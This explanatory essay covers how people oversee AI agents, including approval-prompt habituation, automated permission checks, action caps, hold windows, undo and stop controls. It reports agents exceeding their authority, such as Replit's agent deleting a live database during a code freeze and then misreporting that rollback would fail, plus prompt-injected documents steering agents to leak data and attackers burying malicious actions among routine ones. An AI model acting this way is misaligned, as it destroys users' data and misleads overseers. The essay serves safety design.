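Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps appearing and doesn't seem to matter. It starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared. A five-day study by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that attention to warnings declined over the working week and recovered only partly between days.

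Habituation also changes what people do. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes 102 students who spent three weeks choosing apps to install on their own phones. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, yet they heeded them much less by the end. So people can habituate without facing hundreds of prompts.

Some of the students saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. They also became less careful, but much more slowly, and BYU News, from the researchers' university, reports a 20% improvement. That is a useful gain, but a coding agent can ask more questions in an hour than those students saw in a week, so the benefit may wear off sooner.

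Habituation can also spread from harmless messages to important ones. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), people who had got used to a frequent notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how similar the two messages looked and felt, and tiredness didn't explain it. A 2025 paper with the same main title reports that designers can reduce the effect by making the warning look different or require a different response.

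Approval prompts usually look the same whatever the action, so a command that wipes a disk appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as one that lists files. In Anthropic's study, the planted prompt differed from the others only in its text. A product could instead make the translator type the recipient's surname before it sends an email with an attachment, which would force her to look at the name. If she had to do this 20 times a day, though, she would probably learn to copy the name from the screen without thinking.

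Many users know they don't read every permission request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

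Something similar happens when people review code written by agents. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably became more likely to approve, and the other 35% less likely. Better agents could explain some of the increase, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggests that habituation explains more of it.

### Showing what the action will do

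Even a careful overseer needs a prompt that explains what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved something without enough information, typically because the prompt showed a command instead of its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in that script.

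An action can look harmless even when the approval prompt describes it accurately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

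The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
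| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last version included a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and highlighted the relevant steps. It did best, but most of its improvement over the short description came from the extra information. After statistical adjustment, it did about eight percentage points better than the full log, and the true effect could plausibly be zero.

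The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. With 50 prompts a day, the median times imply about 28 minutes of reading instead of 14. Few people would keep that up, and an experiment with 12 decisions can't show how soon they would start to skim. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for rare actions.

### Asking less often, or asking about the plan

Many users already reduce the number of prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. A product can instead require approval only for some actions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can by default edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They have to ask before submitting a job. They also have to ask before changing files elsewhere in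 the user's home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise edit its own settings and give itself more permissions.

However, fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In a second version of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight harmless actions out of 18 by itself and sent the other ten to a person, including all seven that went too far. People blocked only 54% of those seven, no better than the 60% blocked by people who answered all 18 prompts. The session may have been too short for the extra prompts to tire anyone.

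A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% for people who answered every prompt. Overall, the rule-writers blocked only about 40% of the seven. Yan didn't assign all of them at random, so part of the difference could come from who they were. But they may also have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing rules.

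Another remedy is to ask once about a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two systems that ask about plans. ACE, a research system, replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with such questions. If the translator's agent proposes to delete every message with a banner at the top, she can object before it deletes the accountant's letter.

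A plan also lets her reject an approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products distinguish rejecting an approach from refusing one action, because an agent that isn't allowed to delete a letter may look for another way to get rid of it. But the agent still needs to ask her again when the email is ready, because a plan leaves out details such as Anna's address. Devin also asks its users again when the code is ready.

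### How many prompts can one person answer?

If a reviewer's attention runs out, a product should use it where it does the most good. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

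Suppose the translator is such a reviewer, and her agents take 100 actions in a day, one of them dangerous. If they ask about all 100 and the dangerous one could come at any point, she has about a 56% chance of catching it. If software picks the 25 riskiest actions and the agents ask only about those, she catches the dangerous one whenever it is among them. She is therefore safer with a quarter of the prompts if the software includes the dangerous action more than about 56% of the time.

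Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, most chosen because they were hard to judge. An automated scorer rated each action's risk, and Turan varied how many actions went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
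| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for approval of every action was worse in each case. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody fitted the fatigue curve to real people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. For people like them, asking less often within a session could at best raise the refusal rate from 5% to 17%. The larger problem is that they weren't reading closely even at the start.

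An organisation could measure its reviewers' capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many requests each reviewer handles and planting known errors among them to see how many the reviewer catches. If the queue grows beyond the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. These measures would also make approval prompts harder to exploit. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got it past the reviewer 40% of the time when the system asked for approval of most routine actions.

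### Letting software answer

Auto mode removes most approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that only read information, and edits inside the project folder, run without a check. A model examines nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which may contain hidden instructions.

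In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

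Unclear instructions make the check much less reliable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks that deliberately left open which files or systems the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The check never examined edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because the tasks were so different. Anthropic has also strengthened the check since the April test.

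The email to the wrong Anna is more like these tasks than like the planted commands. If a similar check screened the translator's agent, it would receive her request to write to Anna and the agent's command to email someone called Anna, but not the address book, so it couldn't tell that there were two Annas. Anthropic wants auto mode to block such guesses, as when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. But a rule strict enough to stop the email to the wrong Anna would also stop one to the right Anna, unless the translator had given the address herself.

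Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for several plans. Most people who use these products will therefore answer far fewer approval prompts than they did a year ago.

### The case for helping people judge

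Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of automated systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. Companies may make this worse by training models on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the models learn to produce more of them.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the cases that the software and the agent couldn't settle, after a long stretch of not having to judge anything. That is close to the position of the drivers in Gold's experiment, who had to take over from an automated car with an accident ahead.

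Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that require more of people. A product might have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them at a risky step what evidence would change their mind. It might also let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Employers could test reviewers with planted errors, rotate them between tasks and enforce breaks. Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks as a supplement, for properties that don't require judgment.

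They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They partly accept that better tools would help, but argue that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer and that no interface can remove a reviewer's fatigue. They also acknowledge that users may dislike the extra effort and that employers could misuse the monitoring.

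The evidence for automated screening is more direct. Anthropic measured people and software on the same commands, while Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and on users' self-reports, and don't test whether their remedies help people catch more of an agent's mistakes. The case for letting software decide seems strong when a command is dangerous no matter who runs it.

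But the testers in Anthropic's study answered ordinary permission prompts, the kind that Mitchell and colleagues criticise, so the result doesn't show how well people would do with a few well-designed questions. Hossain's volunteers approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the prompt spelled out the consequence, so the design could matter a great deal.

A freelance translator who works alone also can't rotate reviewers or bring in a second one. She would do best with software that blocks obviously destructive commands and prompts her only for information it lacks, such as which Anna she meant to email. If that is the only prompt she sees all morning, and it shows the address beside the last message from that client, she has a reasonable chance of noticing a wrong address.

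## Limiting the damage an agent can do during a lapse

The translator will sometimes look away at the wrong moment or click Allow without reading. Software can still limit how much her agent does before she notices, just as a daily withdrawal limit restricts what a thief can take with a stolen bank card.

### Ten minutes away, in dollars

Suppose an agent takes 30 irreversible actions an hour, 1% of them are wrong, and each error costs $500. If the overseer leaves for ten minutes, the agent takes five of these actions before she returns:

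expected loss = 5 × 0.01 × $500 = $25

worst case = 5 × $500 = $2,500

If the software allows only one irreversible action per unattended period and holds the rest for her approval, the worst case while she is away falls to $500 and the expected loss to $5. But four actions are waiting for her, and if she approves them without reading them, they add back the other $20 of expected loss.

The cap helps more when errors come in runs. If errors are independent, the chance of two or more in the same ten minutes is about one in a thousand, so the cap rarely prevents anything. But an agent that has picked the wrong Anna may well use her address all morning. If errors always came in fives, the expected loss would still be $25, but the overseer would lose the full $2,500 in one absence out of a hundred. With the cap, she would lose $500 and could spot the problem before the other four actions went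 ahead.

The software could instead hold every irreversible action until she is back to review it. Suppose it recognises 92% of them, as Operator did in OpenAI's test, and she catches 13.6% of the errors it shows her, as Anthropic's testers did:

share of errors stopped = 0.92 × 0.136 = 12.5%

expected loss = $25 × (1 − 0.125) = about $22

The pause saves about $3. It also leaves the worst case at $2,500, since she could approve five mistakes in a row. A better reviewer changes the result far more than a longer pause would:

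| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | $22 |
| 60%, like the people in Yan's experiment who approved every action | $11 |
| 89%, like Claude Code's auto mode | $5 |
| 100% | $2 |

The action rate, error rate and cost in the table are invented, and the percentages come from different systems doing different tasks, so the table is not a basis for predicting any real product's losses.

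Losses could still exceed the $500 ceiling. If the software overlooks 8% of irreversible actions, there is about a one-in-three chance that it fails to count at least one of the five. The ceiling also assumes that no single action costs more than $500, but a single command that empties a database could cost more. A useful cap therefore has to count what an action affects, such as files, recipients or money. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works out which files a command would delete and cancels the whole deletion if there are too many.

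Designers also have to decide what resets the count. If any mouse movement does, an overseer answering messages on the same computer will keep renewing the agent's allowance without looking at the agent. Resetting the count only after she has reviewed the agent's work would be safer.

### When nobody answers

A product that asks for approval needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. *Right to History* (2026) presents a design for controlling and recording what agents do. In this design, an action that matches a hold rule waits for a person's decision while the agent continues with other work, and the system rejects the action if nobody answers before a deadline.

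*Faramesh* (2026) adds a step between a person's approval and the agent's action. The software first checks the action again against the current rules and circumstances, which could matter after a long absence. If the translator has since forbidden the agent to email clients, the message to Anna shouldn't go out, even though she approved it earlier. But the check can use only information the software has, so it wouldn't help if she had phoned Anna and agreed on another day.

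Refusal is a good default for an email, which she can send later, but not halfway through a change of flights. The product should therefore ask her about both cancelling the old ticket and buying the new one before the agent does either.

A refusal may also come too late for other actions that the agent started at the same time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used toolkits for building agents, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, only the action awaiting approval was paused, and another action launched in the same step went ahead while the prompt was on the screen. The translator's agent might ask to email Anna about moving the call and, in the same step, delete Thursday's call from the calendar. The translator could refuse the email and still lose the calendar entry.

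This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real AI models. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear, but an attacker's instructions could trigger it reliably. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action with outside effects must pass through. It blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. The program protects the user only if the agent has no other way to reach the outside world.

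### Holding an action before it takes effect

A hold window is a fixed delay between an agent's decision to act and the action taking effect, during which someone can cancel the action. Gmail's Undo Send, for example, lasts up to 30 seconds. The window adds its full length to the time to irreversible effect. The translator couldn't look away at all from an email that went out four seconds after the wrong address appeared, but a 30-second window would let her look away for 30 seconds.

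Unlike refusal by default, a hold window lets the action go ahead if nobody responds, so it has to outlast the lapse. In the ten-minute example, the agent takes an irreversible action every two minutes. With a 30-second window, the overseer has only a one-in-four chance of returning in time to cancel anything. With a ten-minute window, she could still cancel all five actions, although she would have less than two minutes to cancel the oldest. That window would also delay every correct email by ten minutes, which is fine for a quote but too long for a message saying that someone is running five minutes late.

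Cordon instead holds actions until the whole task is finished. It puts outgoing messages in an outbox and changes files in a shadow copy that looks real to the agent. At the end, the software checks everything together and either releases it all or discards it all. The translator could come back after an hour and find the morning's emails and file changes in one place, with none of them final. This can't work if the agent needs Anna's reply to continue, because the first email has to go out before the task is finished.

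### Undo

In *GoEX* (2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than a proposed command. They suggested that an agent should therefore act first and let the user undo whatever turned out badly. Their software could leave a database change provisional until the user accepted it, and it tracked files with Git, a program that records successive versions. For each action on an online service, a developer or an AI model could supply another action to reverse it.

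A reversing action written by a model may not work, so GoEX recorded which ones had failed, with the aim that the model would be "wrong at most once". A single failure could still lose a tax form, although GoEX could also copy an email before deleting it. GoEX could not undo a sent email, so Patil and colleagues proposed limiting the agent's access, for example by letting it read messages but not send them.

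In 2025, researchers used undo to make agents more capable as well as safer. *POLAR* (2026) describes how STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services, records its actions, and a dedicated undo agent reverses them if a repair makes things worse. STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two standard tests, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026).

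*NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services tell an agent whether it can undo each action and, if so, by when. When a task combines several actions, the earliest deadline applies to the whole task. If the translator's agent moved a letter to a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days and booked a room that could be cancelled for free within an hour, she would have one hour to undo the whole job. A product could show her that deadline, which would be more useful than a general warning to watch the agent.

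*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back in only 27 of them, and a way to reverse effects outside the agent's own system in even fewer.

Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy someone else's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, later changed another paragraph, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's edit but also erased the later change in all four versions of the test. Merging the versions instead kept the later change, but a person still had to resolve two edits to the same line. An overseer who is away for longer therefore risks losing more when she restores an old copy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with other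 agents that have since built on them.

Restoring files may not restore everything else. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences from the original state, and the agent couldn't resume its task in any of 15 trials. Cordon discarded its shadow copy in about four milliseconds, and all 15 tasks could continue. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a related problem, in which programs still running keep information from before the files were restored.

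Reversing actions can fail too. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that works backwards through a log, reversing later steps before the ones they depended on, and returns an error if a reversal fails. *UndoBench* (2026) found that agents often repeated an action when the confirmation of the first attempt got lost. A client might then receive the same invoice twice, and the agent could recall one copy without knowing there was another.

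### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had put the project under a code freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change, but the agent deleted the live database. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a backup had existed all along and the app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr, which isn't a neutral source, blames the wrong answer partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation. An overseer who comes back to a disaster should therefore check the backup system itself to find out what can be recovered, rather than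 rely on the agent's answer.

Nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze, and Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw failed for much the same reason. Replit also used one database for previews, tests and live data, so an ordinary experiment could reach real records. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

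Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent can't modify the live database but can view live data through a read-only copy. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* adds that the agent saves snapshots of the project as it works, including its files, the conversation and connected databases. If this arrangement had been in place in July 2025, the same command would have wiped test data, and Lemkin could have been away for a week without losing a live record.

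However, changes made in the test database eventually have to reach the live one. When a user publishes an app, Replit warns about possible data loss, offers a trial on a temporary copy and asks for approval before copying structural changes to the live database. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the update deletes the column's data. Separating the databases protects the live data while nobody is watching, but a careless approval can still destroy some of it. A user who deletes a whole live database by mistake has seven days to ask Replit to restore it.

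Separation also fails if the agent can find a way around it, as the agent at PocketOS did. It suits some jobs better than others. The translator's agent could practise sorting on a copy of her inbox, but it has to use the real account to email Anna.

### A stop control that works from any device

Yue had to run to her computer because the messages she sent from her phone went to the agent, which carried on. A stop control is more reliable if it cuts off the agent's access to email and files without needing the agent's cooperation. If every action passes through one checkpoint on the network, the user can close that checkpoint from a phone, a laptop or someone else's computer.

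*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a pause control for agents that use ordinary on-screen interfaces. It freezes the agent at the end of the current step. If the agent was still working out its next action when the user paused it, the software discards that action when it arrives. The control can't reverse anything the agent has already sent, and it marks steps such as a completed payment as irreversible so that users don't expect an undo button to work on them.

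Many existing toolkits give weaker protection. In all six that Khan tested, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the software reported that the run was cancelled. A user who saw that confirmation might reasonably stop watching while an email was still being sent.

A stop control can limit damage only after someone notices a problem, not during the lapse itself. In the ten-minute example, an agent that repeats the same mistake every two minutes costs $250 a minute, so a stop button on the phone in the overseer's hand could easily be worth more than one on a computer upstairs.

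### Stopping a coding agent before it acts

Another AI model can also check each action while the overseer is away. In September 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, presented HiSentinel, a small model that looks at every action a coding agent proposes before it runs. It can do one of three things:

- allow the action
- redirect the agent, by blocking the action and explaining what to change
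- pause the agent and ask a person for missing information or permission.

HiSentinel was trained on recordings of coding agents at work. A larger model judged each decision after seeing what happened next, and HiSentinel learned to make similar judgments using only what was known beforehand.

One reason to check actions in advance is that the first visible sign of trouble may come too late. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs in which half the agents had made their decisive mistake by step 7. The runs typically became impossible to rescue around step 12, but the first observable failure appeared around step 16. Even an overseer who never looked away might therefore notice the problem about four steps too late. "Impossible to rescue" here means that the agent would fail at its task, which is much less serious than deleting a database.

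HiSentinel helped the weaker of two agents more. On 50 programming tasks, the open model Qwen3-Coder solved 30% alone and 44% with HiSentinel checking its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 60% to 66%, a difference of three tasks, and used about 58% more text in total. On another 100 tasks, from which researchers had removed important details, Qwen3-Coder improved from 23% to 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 58% to 61%.

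With Qwen3-Coder, HiSentinel intervened 242 times on the 50 tasks. The team rated 109 interventions as helpful, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. Eight tasks that had failed now succeeded, and one that had succeeded now failed. A person might have found the neutral interventions exhausting to deal with, but an agent can read an unnecessary correction and carry on.

HiSentinel's ability to redirect the agent matters most during a lapse, because it works with no one at the screen. When HiSentinel pauses the agent to ask a question, the work stops until the overseer comes back, though a question such as "Which Anna do you mean?" would be worth the wait. But the team trained HiSentinel to judge whether stepping in would help finish the task, so it might allow an action that finishes the task and harms somebody else.

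*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a way to see what a command does without risking the real files. The software copies the agent's whole working environment, runs the command, and keeps the result only if the reviewer approves it. The reviewer can look at what happened instead of guessing from the command. The software cuts off the network during the trial because it couldn't undo anything sent from the machine.

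### Data that has already left

Leaks are the hardest case for every method that relies on restoring an earlier state. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes that a request to an online service can't be "un-sent" by restoring files. Even if the translator persuades the wrong client to delete her quote, the client may already have read the price.

Capping the number of actions also helps little, since one message can hold 45,000 customer records. Restricting what the agent can read and where it can send things is more effective. The translator could let the agent reply only to people who have already written to her in the same conversation. That would have stopped the email to the wrong Anna if the right Anna had started the thread.

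Even an action that looks like reading can leak data. When an agent opens a web page, it may include private information in the address it requests, and whoever runs the site can record that information. Waghmare and Sufi built a rule that treats every contact with an unapproved destination as irreversible once an agent has read any data. They tested it on 29 cases from recordings of agents that attackers had tricked, where they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that allowed all reading would have caught 18. The other 11 all involved visits to web pages.

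Sometimes no single step looks wrong, as with the file of raw invoices for the auditor. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a fault, reads a log containing a secret key, and posts a summary of the log to a team chat. The agent needs to read the log and the team expects an update, but the summary includes the key.

Cordon tracks which earlier results went into each new one, so it can connect the chat message to the log. The team tried it on 45 tasks that ended in harm if nothing intervened. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time and detected another five afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the result isn't an estimate of how it would do in practice. But the comparison suggests that checking actions one by one, as most approval prompts require, will miss some harms however carefully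 people read.

### Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one

Caps, holds and refusals depend on the software correctly identifying irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each. The examples below show how the translator's agent might apply these rules.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading subject lines | Act |
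| Restorable | Moving a receipt to another folder | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from a budget agreed in advance |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open her files | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a quote | Never act without a person |

An action counts as restorable only if the software has a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An unknown action counts as irreversible until somebody classifies it.

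The researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. One of the two researchers checked 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, and agreed with only half. He moved 67 tools to a more serious class and six to a less serious one. His review shows that even someone who helped write the definitions can disagree with the resulting labels, but it doesn't show which labels are right, because he was the only reviewer and relied heavily on the AI system's suggestions.

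Some labels are wrong only in particular circumstances. The researchers had labelled Git's commit command, which saves a set of changes, as restorable. When they used it halfway through merging two versions of a project, the recommended undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. Closing a browser tab is even harder to classify, because any single label will be wrong for some users. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

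### The cost of waiting

An agent that treats every doubtful action as irreversible spends much of its time waiting for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recordings of ordinary tasks without an attack and counted 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per task. Of the 770 tasks the agent had originally completed successfully, only 119, about 15%, would have finished without a request. The other 651 would have stalled if the overseer was away.

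The ten-minute example gives a rough idea of when waiting is worthwhile. The software holds an average of 4.6 of the five actions for about five minutes each, which adds 23 minutes of delay. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors, this delay saves about $3, so it is worthwhile only if each minute of delay costs less than about 14 cents, before counting the reviewer's own time. With a perfect reviewer, it saves $23, and each minute could cost up to a dollar.

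An email about Thursday's call can probably wait without harm. But if the price of a train ticket rises by $40 while the translator is in the kitchen, the delay costs more than even a perfect review of all five actions would save on average.
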